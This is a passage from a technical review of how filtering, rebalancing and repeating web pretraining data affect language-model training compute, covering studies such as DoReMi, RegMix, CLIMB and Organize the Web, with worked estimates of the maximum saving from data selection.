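The more important question is whether this holds for larger pools. The researchers compared raw text with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, using pools from 670 million to 10 billion tokens and models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the point at which a model trained on raw text first beat the best loss that a model of the same size could reach with any amount of training on the filtered text.

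With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text caught up with filtered text after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over a 2-billion-token pool, and ten over the 10-billion-token pool. The pool grew 15-fold, but the training tokens needed grew about 150-fold. With an 80-million-parameter model, raw text caught up on the smallest pool but not on the largest. Larger models needed far fewer passes.

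These results imply that raw text beats filtered text only if the model grows along with the pool. To project the crossing for the full 240-trillion-token pool, the researchers fitted two scaling laws. One fixes training tokens at 600 per parameter, a ratio they took from the model DeepSeek V4. The other fixes epochs at four, following Muennighoff and colleagues. Both laws fit the measured points closely and predict a crossing near 10³⁰ FLOP.

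The close fits are weak evidence that the projection is reliable, because both fits are extended to runs unlike any in the study. By the 6ND formula, a 10³⁰ FLOP run at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for about 42 epochs, and a four-epoch run at the same compute would train one with about 170 trillion. The largest model in the experiments had 7 billion. Some of the crossing points behind the fits are also extrapolations from runs that stopped before raw text had caught up, and loss did not fall steadily in runs with more than about 100 epochs.

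The projection covers only the comparison with the RefinedWeb rules. The crossing with DCLM-Baseline probably comes earlier, because that filter leaves about a sixth as much text.

### Junk in the training data

The researchers also added two kinds of deliberately bad text to the 670-million-token sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and joined randomly chosen ones into documents. The second was additional Common Crawl pages with their words shuffled.

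Small models did worse with either kind. As the models grew, the gap closed, and scrambled pages became useful. At 330 million parameters, adding scrambled pages gave a lower loss than the raw sample alone after about 11 billion training tokens, 16 times the size of the sample. The exception was the largest addition, eight times the size of the sample, which had not caught up after 100 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues expect it would have with more training.

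Their explanation is that a scrambled page still shows which words occur together. A shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still puts "France" near "Paris". Random strings contain no such signal, yet they did little harm to large models, and adding an amount equal to 20 percent of the sample even helped slightly. The researchers suggest the strings may have helped by regularising the model, as weight decay does, or by happening to resemble real text.

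The researchers did find one kind of damage, which was that the model trained on additional scrambled pages lost its advantage when they measured only its prediction of each page's first token. Scrambling changes which words come first on a page, and at that point there is no earlier text to show whether the page is scrambled. This matters little in practice, since most uses give a model more than a few tokens of context.

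These tests cover nonsense, not falsehood. Fluent text stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen could teach a model the wrong answer. To check how common such text is, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages containing rare keywords from four MMLU subjects and asked GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0. Most of the pages did neither. The check was very small and relied on a model's judgment.

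### Why large models tolerate bad text

Mohri and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on the simplest neural network with a limited capacity. The network predicts an output by multiplying its input by a matrix of rank r, where r limits how many independent patterns it can store. The data comes from several tasks whose inputs do not overlap, such as useful prose and spam. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on up to σ_ρ are the strengths of the patterns in all the tasks together, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

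noise + σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ

A network with enough capacity stores every pattern, and the sum disappears. A smaller network has to drop the weakest patterns, including useful ones if they are weaker than the spam patterns. Filtering out the spam frees capacity for useful patterns. This matches the experiments, in which filters helped small models most, and could explain why the best BETR filter loosened as models grew even when no data was repeated.

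The result assumes unlimited data, so it explains why training on bad text doesn't hurt a large model, but not why such text helps.

A further model covers when filtering should improve accuracy. It treats a well-trained large model as if it predicts by a vote among similar training examples. Let p be the share of the vote that goes to the correct answer without a filter, w the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, and c the share of correct examples that it keeps. The filter then reduces the loss by

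−ln[p + (1 − p) × w/c]

Filtering helps only if w, the share of wrong examples it keeps, is smaller than c, the share of correct ones. If p is 0.5 and the filter keeps 5 percent of the wrong examples and 10 percent of the correct ones, the loss falls by 0.29. If p is 0.9, the same filter reduces it by only 0.05. If p is 0.9 and a stricter filter keeps 5 percent of the wrong examples but only 2 percent of the correct ones, the loss rises by 0.14. A strict filter can therefore do harm by removing the few pages that cover a rare fact, even when the text it keeps is good.

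The study lists many limits. Its models were all ordinary dense networks, and mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to bad data. The researchers did not change the order or weight of documents during training, or test what happens after further training on instructions. Duplicates are rare in a small sample but common in the full pool. The pool also predates 2023, so it has little of the machine-written text now on the web. The researchers did not test machine rewrites of good pages either, and these might only delay the crossing if low-quality pages add real information.

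### Filtering changes the shape of the learning curve

A filtered token is worth a fixed number m of ordinary tokens only if filtering shifts the learning curve sideways without changing its shape. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues tested this in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026). They built 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 of them filtered in different ways and 9 containing machine rewrites, and trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They fitted a scaling law to each dataset, using the models' loss on a range of outside texts.

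Ardalani and colleagues found that filtering changed every constant in the scaling law. In the form used by Hoffmann and colleagues, a sideways shift would change only B and leave α, β, A and E the same. The exponents did not move in a consistent direction. As the researchers applied filters one after another, one exponent rose when they removed offensive pages, fell when they removed garbled pages and again when they removed pages with few incoming links, then rose after deduplication.

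A higher exponent makes loss fall faster, but it usually came with a higher coefficient, which raises the loss. Across the 14 filtered datasets, the rank correlations between each exponent and its coefficient were 0.88 and 0.96. One dataset can therefore give higher loss than another in small training runs but lower loss in large ones, and Ardalani and colleagues often saw this.

The location of such crossings is hard to predict. If we write compute-optimal loss as E + K/C^γ, two datasets with the same E cross where

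C^(γ₂ − γ₁) = K₂/K₁

In the study's fits, the exponent γ ranged from 0.10 to 0.13. If two curves' exponents differ by 0.01, the curves cross at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP when one coefficient is 1.6 times the other, and at about 10²³ FLOP when it is 1.7 times the other. A 6 percent error in one coefficient therefore moves the crossing about 400-fold.

The same problem affects the study's largest claims. It reports that removing exact duplicates, which cut the dataset to 83 percent of its size, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well reduced it by another factor of 10, but the reported total reduction is a factor of 300 rather than 1,000, so the three figures cannot all refer to the same loss. The researchers extended the curves behind these figures to 10³⁵ FLOP, about ten trillion times the compute of their largest runs. Small errors in a fitted curve become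 large errors in compute once the curve is nearly flat. Their finding that rankings change with scale is much better supported than these multipliers.

### How the studies fit together

Fang and colleagues conclude that filtering remains important as models grow, while Mohri and colleagues conclude that the best filter is eventually no filter. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

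| Study | What the researchers compared | Repetition | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | The best-matched tenth of image-caption pairs with all of them | Up to 50 epochs of the tenth | 18 image tasks | All pairs won beyond 450 million samples |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | The top 3, 10, 30 and 100% of cleaned text | None | Ten benchmarks | The best share rose with compute |
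| Fang and colleagues | DCLM-Baseline with RefinedWeb text | Ten epochs against one | 22 tasks | DCLM-Baseline won, given more weight decay |
| Mohri and colleagues | Raw text with five filtered versions | As much as helped | Loss on three kinds of outside text | Raw text won for large enough models |
| Ardalani and colleagues | 14 filtered datasets and 9 with rewrites | Not given | Loss on outside text | Rankings changed with scale |

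The two studies differ mainly in training budget, which can easily change which dataset gives the better model. Fang and colleagues stopped at the number of tokens needed for one pass over the looser dataset, where a strict filter needs only a small advantage to win. Mohri and colleagues set no limit. On their 10-billion-token pool, a 1-billion-parameter model needed ten passes over the raw text to beat the best result on the filtered text. The filtered text was 13 percent of the pool, so a run of that length would repeat it about 77 times.

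A developer who judges models by exam-style tests will also keep a strict filter up to larger training runs than one who judges them by loss. Scores on these tests improve with text on a few subjects, which a strict filter supplies, while loss on general web pages improves with wide coverage. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filters could raise school-science scores while making models worse at predicting good text. The three benchmarks that Mohri and colleagues checked followed roughly the same trend as loss, but with much more noise. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, training on repeated DCLM-Baseline text gave a bigger lead on MMLU than on the 22-task average.

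The two projected budgets also refer to different filters. A developer would drop the quality classifier on an already clean pool at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would drop the cleaning rules at 10³⁰ FLOP. The BETR formula for the DCLM pool also reaches 100 percent near 10³⁰, but that is a coincidence, because the formula compares different sets of text and assumes no repetition.

The best filter also depends on language. Mohri and colleagues tested only on English text, and their raw pool performed best even though most of its tokens fail the English filter. A developer of a multilingual model should loosen the cleaning rules at a much smaller training budget.

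## Does rebalancing subjects and formats add a separate gain?

The filters described so far score pages one at a time and keep those above a single cut-off. A developer can also sort the pages into groups, such as science, sport and cooking, and decide what share of the training text comes from each. These shares, called the domain mixture, determine how many tokens of science the model trains on, but not which science pages they come from.

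Rebalancing a fixed crawl is a form of selection, because giving one group a larger share means keeping more of its pages and dropping more of the others. The ceiling already includes any gain from rebalancing, since the best possible selection would also have the best mixture. The practical question is how much rebalancing adds to the filters developers already use. In the most direct test, it raised average benchmark accuracy by 3 points on text without a quality filter and by 1 to 2 points on text with one. The gain probably shrinks in large training runs, because the favoured subjects run out of pages.

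### Finding a mixture with small models

No developer can afford to try many mixtures at full size, so the methods rely on small models. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, tuned the mixture of The Pile, a public dataset that combines 22 sources, including a Common Crawl extract, scientific papers, program code and books. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the dataset's original mixture.
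2. Train a second model of the same size. At each step, compute its excess loss on every source, which is its loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text, and raise the weight of the sources where the excess is largest.
3. Average the weights over the whole second run, and use them as the mixture for the large model.

In step 2, the program multiplies each source's weight by e raised to the power of its excess loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The weight of a source with an excess loss of 0.1 grows about 10 percent relative to that of a source with none. Excess loss is high only where the reference model has learned something that the second model hasn't. If the program used plain loss, random strings would gain weight for no benefit, because they have a high loss for any model. The method gives the largest relative increase to the source on which the second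 model lags most, and it doesn't use any benchmark.

Xie and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the new mixture. After 75,000 steps, it matched the accuracy that a model trained on The Pile's original mixture reached after 200,000, which reduced computation by a factor of 2.6. The factor falls to about 2.2 if the two small runs are included, since they used 8 percent as much computation as the full 200,000-step run.

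The speedup depended on the small model. With small models of 150 million or 1 billion parameters, the large model reached the baseline accuracy only about twice as fast. On another dataset, which had 8 sources, the first round of tuning gave no clear gain over equal shares of each source. The mixture from a second round did as well as one that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

Much of the saving on The Pile may come from correcting a poor original mixture. The new mixture raised the Common Crawl extract from 11 to 61 percent of the tokens and cut scientific preprints from arXiv from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. A dataset built from Common Crawl alone has no such imbalance to correct.

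Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, tested this more directly on 17 of The Pile's sources. They treat the search as a prediction problem:

1. Train 512 tiny models, with 1 million parameters each, on a billion tokens apiece, every one with a different random mixture.
2. Fit a set of decision trees that predicts a model's loss from its mixture.
3. Use the trees to predict the loss for a very large number of new mixtures. A million predictions take less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor.
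4. Average the 100 best mixtures and train the large model on the result.

This took about a tenth of the computation that DoReMi's search used. Liu and colleagues chose to minimise loss on the Common Crawl extract because that loss tracked benchmark scores better than loss on Wikipedia or any other source.

Liu and colleagues' models averaged 45.1 percent on 14 benchmarks when trained on The Pile's original mixture and 47.3 percent when trained on the RegMix mixture. A model trained only on The Pile's Common Crawl extract, with no tuning of the mixture, scored 46.8 percent, the same as one trained on DoReMi's mixture. So 1.7 of the 2.2 points came from dropping the other sources, and rebalancing added 0.5. Liu and colleagues don't report a compute multiplier.

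RegMix relies on mixtures ranking in the same order for small and large models. Liu and colleagues checked this on 64 models with 1 billion parameters each, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This is strong evidence for the assumption up to 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens, but the rankings of filters have changed in longer runs.

### Web pages without labels

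DoReMi and RegMix need a dataset that is already divided into labelled parts, and a web crawl is not. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) creates the parts automatically. It embeds each document, groups the embeddings into 1,000 clusters, and drops the clusters with low scores from quality classifiers, which leaves 240. It then merges similar clusters into about 20.

The search for the best shares resembles RegMix but runs in rounds. Diao and colleagues train 64 small models on random mixtures and fit a predictor to their scores. They train 32 more on mixtures that the predictor ranks highly, refit it, and finish with another 16. Doubling the number of small runs raised the final score by another 0.7 points, so the standard 112 runs had not found the best mixture.

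CLIMB tested its mixture on a model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, training it on 40 billion more. The model's average on six reasoning benchmarks was 56.5 percent before this extra training. It rose to 57.9 with random text, 59.2 with DoReMi's mixture, 59.4 with RegMix's and 60.4 with CLIMB's. CLIMB's search had used three of the six benchmarks as targets, but its gain over random text was about the same on those three (2.5 points) as on the others (2.4 points).

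These scores can't be converted into a compute multiplier, because the comparison covers only the last 0.4 percent of training. The mixture was also extreme, with four clusters holding most of the weight. When Diao and colleagues built a dataset for training a model from scratch, they found it needed a more balanced mixture. They argue that a model with a strong foundation can concentrate on a few important subjects, while a new model needs breadth.

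Another limitation of embedding clusters is that they mostly reflect a page's subject. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) labels pages by both topic, such as health or politics, and format, such as tutorial, product page or academic writing, with 24 categories for each. The researchers had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, label a sample of 100,000 pages under each scheme. They trained small classifiers to imitate those labels, then ran them on 200 billion tokens that had already been through cleaning rules and deduplication. The two labels were nearly independent, so a page's topic reveals little about its format.

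For each scheme, Wettig and colleagues then ran a version of RegMix, training 512 models with 50 million parameters each. They looked for the token shares that best helped a model predict correct answers in MMLU and HellaSwag. They combined the two schemes by multiplying the shares. If 20 percent of tokens should come from science and 10 percent from tutorials, 2 percent should come from science tutorials.

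For each mixture, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained on 29 billion tokens. Without a quality filter, changing the topic shares raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 2.1 points, changing the format shares raised it by 1.8, and changing both raised it by 3.0. The separate gains add up to 3.9, so the effects of topic and format overlap.

The search took about 720 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, compared with 183 hours for the final model. Each of the two schemes required a set of 512 small models, which took about 360 hours. The search would save compute overall only if a developer reused the mixture in much larger runs.

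### Do the gains add up?

Wettig and colleagues combined a mixture with a quality filter by using the mixture to set a token quota for each group, then filling each quota with that group's highest-scoring pages. The cut-off therefore varies by group. The table shows results on the nine benchmarks and on CORE, the 22-task average that Li and colleagues use.

| How the pages were chosen | Nine benchmarks | With rebalancing | CORE | With rebalancing |
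|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the cleaned pool | 51.6 | 54.6 | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2 | 56.2 | 29.1 | 29.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline's classifier | 55.1 | 56.1 | 29.4 | 30.2 |

If the gains were independent, FineWeb-Edu's classifier and rebalancing would together add 5.6 points on the nine benchmarks, but they added 4.6. With DCLM-Baseline's classifier, the sum would be 6.5 points, but the actual gain was 4.5. Rebalancing added a third less on top of FineWeb-Edu's classifier than it did alone, and two thirds less on top of DCLM-Baseline's. On CORE, it added roughly two thirds less on top of either classifier.

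Some of the remaining gain comes from the two benchmarks that the search targeted. With DCLM-Baseline's classifier, rebalancing raised HellaSwag by 4.1 points but lowered scores on four of the nine benchmarks. On the seven benchmarks that the search did not target, rebalancing raised the average score by 3.2 points without a filter, 1.6 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 0.7 with DCLM-Baseline's.

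Wettig and colleagues trained the final models at only one size and length, so they couldn't measure a compute multiplier. They used the 1B-1x scale from Li and colleagues' experiments, where each doubling of computation added about 2 CORE points, which allows a rough conversion. At that rate, rebalancing alone is equivalent to about twice the computation, and rebalancing on top of a filter is equivalent to about 1.3 times. The 1.3 estimate comes from gains of 0.7 and 0.8 points, which are small enough to be noise.

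Rebalancing can improve on filtering alone because a filter uses one cut-off for every subject. A quota stops subjects that the filter scores highly from filling the dataset. Scoring documents independently does not account for what else is in the dataset, and quotas correct this only between groups.

### Filters already change the mixture

The gains overlap because a quality filter also changes the shares of subjects and formats, even though no one sets those shares directly. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised science and technology from 4.1 to 15.8 percent of the text and cut entertainment from 8.1 to 1.6 percent. DCLM-Baseline's classifier raised science only to 8.4 percent and left entertainment at 8.8 percent, but it nearly tripled creative writing and cut product pages from 11.5 to 2.8 percent.

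To measure how much these shifts matter, Wettig and colleagues matched each filter's topic and format shares but picked pages at random within each group. This recovered 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's gain on the nine benchmarks and 35 percent of DCLM-Baseline's. At this scale, FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore works largely as a subject filter, while DCLM-Baseline's depends more on picking better pages within a subject.

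Once both filters had the same mixture of subjects and formats, their averages on the nine benchmarks differed by only 0.1 points. Most of the gap between the two filters in this experiment therefore came from the subjects and formats they favoured. Both filters still beat random picking under the same mixture by about 1.5 points, so choosing pages still matters after the mixture is set.

Rebalancing also did less harm than filtering to a model's ability to predict general web text. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity, where lower is better, on pages held out from the cleaned pool. It was 12.1 for a model trained on random pages, 12.6 after rebalancing, and 14.7 and 14.0 after the two filters. Adding rebalancing to the filters lowered it to 13.8 and 13.7. Coverage matters more in large runs, so a rebalanced mixture could hold up better there than a strict filter, but no one has tested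 this.

### Which subjects deserve more weight?

The best topic shares depend heavily on the test. Science and technology made up 26 percent of the tokens in the mixture tuned for MMLU but 2.3 percent in the one tuned for HellaSwag, where home and hobbies rose to 16.5 percent. The topic shares tuned for MMLU raised the MMLU score by 2.0 points but lowered the HellaSwag score by 4.8. Those tuned for HellaSwag slightly lowered the average on the nine benchmarks.

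Wettig and colleagues' study targeted only two benchmarks, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* criticises it, among other studies, for targeting so few. A mixture tuned on a broader set, like the 39 benchmarks in that paper, might give a smaller gain on MMLU but a larger gain on average.

Choosing subjects by intuition works worse. The same Apple team aimed selection at respected sources such as GitHub and Wikipedia, with uneven results. Targeting all the sources together scored 59.6 percent on the ten benchmarks, slightly less than targeting the best single source. Targeting Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, scored 56.3 percent, barely more than using no selection. Wettig and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues among those who found that crawled text outperforms hand-assembled collections of sources.

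### When a subject runs out

All these experiments drew a small amount of text from a much larger pool. In a large run, a developer who raises a subject's share may run out of pages on it. *RegMix*'s sampling avoids mixtures that put a lot of weight on tiny sources. Wettig and colleagues capped each topic and format at 6.5 times its natural share, because they were taking 30 billion tokens from a pool of 200 billion. Even so, some combinations of topic and format had too few pages, so the researchers used all of those pages and filled the gap with other text.

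If a run uses a fraction f of the pool, a developer can raise a subject's share by at most a factor of 1/f without repeating pages on that subject. A run of 15 trillion tokens from the cleaned 24-trillion-token pool uses 62.5 percent of it, so no subject's share can rise more than 1.6-fold without repetition.

Suppose a subject holds 2 percent of that pool, or 480 billion tokens, and raising its share 6.5-fold to 13 percent does better in small experiments. An increase of this size is realistic because Wettig and colleagues' mixture raised academic writing from 2.7 to 16.9 percent. The table shows how many times a run would go through the subject's pages if it used all of them, and if it used only the best tenth as ranked by a quality filter.

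| Length of run | Tokens needed from the subject | Passes over all its pages | Passes over its best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion | 19.5 billion | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 trillion | 195 billion | 0.4 | 4 |
| 15 trillion | 1.95 trillion | 4 | 41 |

The first row is close to the size of run in which researchers usually compare datasets, and there the subject has enough text even after strict filtering. In the last row, four passes over all the pages lose little, because by the repetition formula they are worth 3.8 passes of fresh text. The 41 passes over the best tenth are worth only about 15, so the 1.95 trillion tokens would be worth about 730 billion fresh ones. The strict filter would be worthwhile only if the subject's best tenth were at least 2.5 times as useful per token as its average page, which is nearly as large as the entire 2.6-fold saving measured for DCLM-Baseline's classifier.

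Filtering and rebalancing therefore depend on the same scarce pages, and their gains should overlap more as the training run gets larger. A developer can loosen the filter for that subject or lower its share towards 2 percent, but either choice gives up part of the gain seen in small experiments. The calculation might be too pessimistic because it assumes that a repeated subject loses value at the same rate as a repeated dataset, even though the model reads other text between repeats.

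*Olmix* (2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, criticises earlier mixing methods for overlooking such limits on data. It also addresses changes to the data during development, when developers keep adding and revising sources and would normally have to repeat the search for a mixture each time. Across five such changes, reusing the earlier mixture matched the results of a full new search with 74 percent less computation, and scores on downstream tasks were 11.6 percent better than without any mixing. The 11.6 percent is a relative improvement in scores, so it can't be compared with the gains in points above or read as a reduction in computation.

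## How large could the total multiplier be?

No one appears to have published a figure for the ceiling. The closest thing is a remark in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, which reports experiments that paired each year's open datasets with each year's open model designs. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, training on the 2025 dataset took 12 times less computation than training on the 2019 one to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The essay notes that "there is only so far we can push this lever" and that most of the datasets are selections from the same Common Crawl.

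The factor of 12 is not an estimate of the ceiling. The 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, so the comparison starts from text that people had already selected. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, gained from broader crawls and better text extraction as well as from filtering. The runs were also very small, since a compute-optimal run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses only about 6 billion tokens.

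Any estimate of the ceiling therefore has to be calculated from other measurements. The useful ones are the share of text that filters keep, the savings from the most targeted filter, and the amount of training that the remaining text can support. The results below are calculated this way, and no source states them.

### The retention bound

Suppose a fraction f of the pool's tokens holds everything that helps on a test, and the rest teaches a model nothing. A random sample of D tokens then contains fD useful ones. A perfect selection would need only those fD tokens, so for a model of the same size it would cut the training computation by a factor of

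1/f

DCLM-Baseline keeps 2.1 percent of Mohri and colleagues' sample, which gives a calculated bound of 48. The RefinedWeb rules keep 13 percent, which gives about 8. DCLM-Baseline keeps 1.6 percent of the whole pool, which would raise its bound to 63, but most of that increase comes from removing duplicates, which matters little in a short training run.

The bound of 48 applies only to tests in English. On a multilingual test, most of the English filter's factor of 3.5 would disappear, and the bound would be closer to 14.

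The true saving must be smaller if the discarded text has some value. Let v be the value of a discarded token relative to a kept one. An average token from the pool is then worth f + (1 − f)v kept tokens, and the saving is

1 / (f + (1 − f)v)

The table shows how quickly a small v reduces the calculated bound.

| Value of a discarded token, relative to a kept one | Filter keeps 2.1% | Filter keeps 13% |
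|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 32 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 14 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 3.8 | 2.9 |

No filter, however strict, can save more than a factor of 1/v, where v is the value of a discarded token relative to a kept one. If discarded tokens are worth 5 percent as much as kept ones, the limit is a factor of 20.

At least for large models, the value v of a rejected token relative to an accepted one is above zero, because Mohri and colleagues' raw sample eventually beat every filtered version of it. The quality classifier alone keeps 16 percent of the tokens in the cleaned pool and saves a factor of 2.6, which implies that v is about 0.27.

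The total multiplier could exceed the bound of 48 for two reasons. DCLM-Baseline's 2.1 percent is the share that one filter kept, and the most useful text could be a smaller share. Discarded text can also lower scores on a particular test, as BETR's saving on ARC-Easy suggested, and v would then be negative.

### When a filter reaches the bound

Filtering can reach the bound when the target is narrow. In one experiment, *CoLoR-Filter* selected one token in 16 from C4 to resemble a collection of books. A model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 1.5 billion selected tokens predicted books as well as one trained on 25 billion random tokens. That is a 17-fold saving, against a retention bound of 16, so the discarded 15 tokens in 16 were almost useless for predicting books.

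The selection itself used most of the computation. If we count in units of passing a billion tokens once through the small scoring model, the costs were:

- about 9 units to train the small models,
- 48 units to score 24 billion tokens with two versions of the small model,
- about 25 units to train the large model on the selected text.

Selecting the text and training on it takes 82 units of compute, compared with 412.5 for training on random text, so the 17-fold saving shrinks to 5-fold. The compute multiplier leaves out the compute used for selection, which becomes a smaller share of the total when a developer trains a much larger model on the selected text. But a ranking good enough to approach the ceiling might need a large scoring model, and selection would then take a lot of compute even for a large training run.

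### Selection aimed at the test

The retention bound is theoretical. The best measured case available is a filter designed to target the same benchmarks used to score it. BETR did this with ten benchmarks and cut the compute needed to reach a given average score by a factor of 4.7, compared with training on the whole cleaned pool.

Better page selection could raise the multiplier above 4.7. BETR ranks pages with a fastText classifier that agreed with the researchers' own similarity ranking on only about three quarters of test pages. Because it scores pages one at a time, it can't avoid picking many pages that teach the same thing. The 4.7 figure also comes from keeping 10 percent of the tokens at every budget, although keeping the top 3 percent worked better in runs below about 10²¹ FLOP.

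Selecting data for ten benchmarks at once is a compromise, and the ceiling for a single narrow test can be far higher than for a broad one. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports scores for ten models, each trained on 140 billion tokens selected for a different benchmark. On eight of the ten benchmarks, all but MMLU and Winogrande, the specialised model scored higher than a model of the same size trained on 1.4 trillion unselected tokens. For those eight, selection therefore reduced the tokens needed by more than a factor of 10.

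The 4.7 could also be too high, because the selection was tuned to the ten benchmarks and its saving shrank in the longer run. The figure also depends on fitted curves, which could make it too high or too low. The factor of 3.1 that BETR saved on benchmarks it had not targeted is a better starting estimate for general ability. Rebalancing subjects doesn't add another factor to either figure, since the ceiling already includes it.

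### From the raw crawl to the cleaned pool

BETR's savings are relative to text that had already been through cleaning rules. To get a ceiling for the raw pool, we have to multiply them by the savings from that cleaning.

There seems to be no published multiplier for that step. Mohri and colleagues come closest, but they report where the curves for raw and cleaned text cross, not how much computation cleaning saves before that point. Other researchers could measure that saving fairly easily, since all of Mohri and colleagues' experiments together took a little over 20,000 GPU-hours and the team has released its configuration files.

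In the meantime, we can calculate a range. If everything the rules discard is worthless, cleaning saves a factor of 7.7. For a lower figure, we can split the discarded 87 percent of tokens into two groups:

- The English filter removes 71.8 percent of all tokens. On an English test, suppose each is worth a tenth of an average token in the cleaned pool. This is a guess.
- The other rules remove a further 15.2 percent. This text is probably no better than what the quality classifier rejects later, and the classifier's 2.6-fold saving implies that its rejects are worth about 70 percent of an average cleaned token.

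An average raw token is then worth 0.13 + 0.718 × 0.1 + 0.152 × 0.7 = 0.31 cleaned tokens, so cleaning reduces the number of tokens needed by a factor of 3.2.

Multiplying this range of 3.2 to 7.7 by BETR's savings gives 10 to 24 for benchmarks the filter did not target and 15 to 36 for benchmarks it did. The upper ends are probably too high. The product is exact only if both savings are measured at the same score, and a model trained on raw text needs ten or more times the computation to reach that score. Cleaning saves less at budgets that large.

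The same multiplication gives 8 to 20 for DCLM-Baseline, well below its retention bound of 48. By the formula above, the text it discards would be worth 3 to 10 percent as much per token as the text it keeps. The 12-fold gain in *pretraining progress is mostly data* also falls within this range, but this is only a loose check because the essay's comparison starts from selected pages and includes gains unrelated to selection.

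### How far the surviving text can stretch

All of these savings come from runs that never used up the good text. In a larger run, the developer has to repeat it, and by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, text is worth at most 16.5 times its size in fresh tokens, however often it is repeated. For DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens, that cap works out to a little over 60 trillion effective tokens.

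A run of 15 trillion tokens stays well below the cap, and a run of 100 trillion comes close to it. The table shows what each run would get from DCLM-Baseline, counting each filtered token as 2.6 tokens of the cleaned 24-trillion-token pool. The last column compares this with training a model of the same size on the cleaned pool. A 100-trillion-token run would have to repeat that pool too.

| Length of run | Passes over DCLM-Baseline | Effective tokens | Worth in cleaned-pool tokens | Calculated saving over the cleaned pool |
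|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 4 | 14 trillion | 36 trillion | 2.4 |
| 100 trillion | 26 | 51 trillion | 133 trillion | 1.5 |

At 15 trillion training tokens, repeating data barely reduces the filter's advantage. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a similarly small effect in a model with 8.7 billion parameters, where four passes over 44 billion tokens gave a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one pass over 178 billion fresh tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, repetition wastes nearly half the training and removes most of the filter's advantage.

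The cap could be much lower than 60 trillion tokens, because DCLM-Baseline has only about 1 trillion tokens without near-duplicates, and the formula would cap that at 16 trillion. A 15-trillion-token run on the deduplicated text would then be equivalent to training on about 10 trillion fresh tokens, and a 100-trillion-token run to only 16 trillion.

Few developers would have enough compute to reach the cap anyway. To get the most out of 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues used 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as a single compute-optimal run would, which took about 7,000 times the computation. If the same ratio held for DCLM-Baseline, getting the most out of it would take about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 60 times the estimated computation for the largest pretraining runs.

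The formula comes from models with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, so applying it to trillions of tokens is an extrapolation. Muennighoff and colleagues note that its results are too optimistic for runs in which the loss starts to rise partway through, as it did for one model after 44 passes over the data. Fang and colleagues found that repetition does less harm when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is high, so a developer who trains a fairly small model for a long time can keep more of the filter's saving than one who uses the same computation to train a larger model.

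### Could an ideal ranking have no ceiling?

The calculations so far treat selection as a fixed, one-time gain. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argue that a good enough ranking of training examples could do better by making errors fall faster as the dataset grows.

A model's error rate normally falls as a power of the number of training examples. Cutting it from 3 percent to 2 percent can take ten times as much data, because most new examples repeat what the model already knows. Sorscher and colleagues ask what would happen if developers trained only on the examples that carry new information.

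They work this out exactly for a perceptron, one of the simplest learning systems. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in its input and outputs yes or no depending on whether the sum is positive. In their setup, a "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" is trained to recover the teacher's weights from the labels. The closer an input is to the teacher's dividing line, the harder it is. They rank the inputs by difficulty, keep a fraction f, and calculate the student's error.

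With random examples, the error falls in inverse proportion to their number. When the student trains on a fixed fraction of the hardest examples, the error first falls exponentially but then returns to the same power law, so a fixed filter gives no lasting gain in the rate of improvement. If that fraction shrinks as the starting pool grows, the error keeps falling at least exponentially. Hard examples help only when data is plentiful; with little data, the student does better training on easy ones, which teach it roughly where the line is.

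If error fell exponentially with the amount of chosen data, the multiplier would have no fixed ceiling. In an invented example, the error is 1/n after n units of random data and e^(−n) after n units of ideally chosen data. Reaching an error of 1 percent then takes 100 random units or 4.6 chosen ones, a multiplier of 22. Reaching 0.1 percent takes 1,000 random units or 6.9 chosen ones, a multiplier of 145. The multiplier keeps growing as the error falls, as long as the pool of data to choose from grows too.

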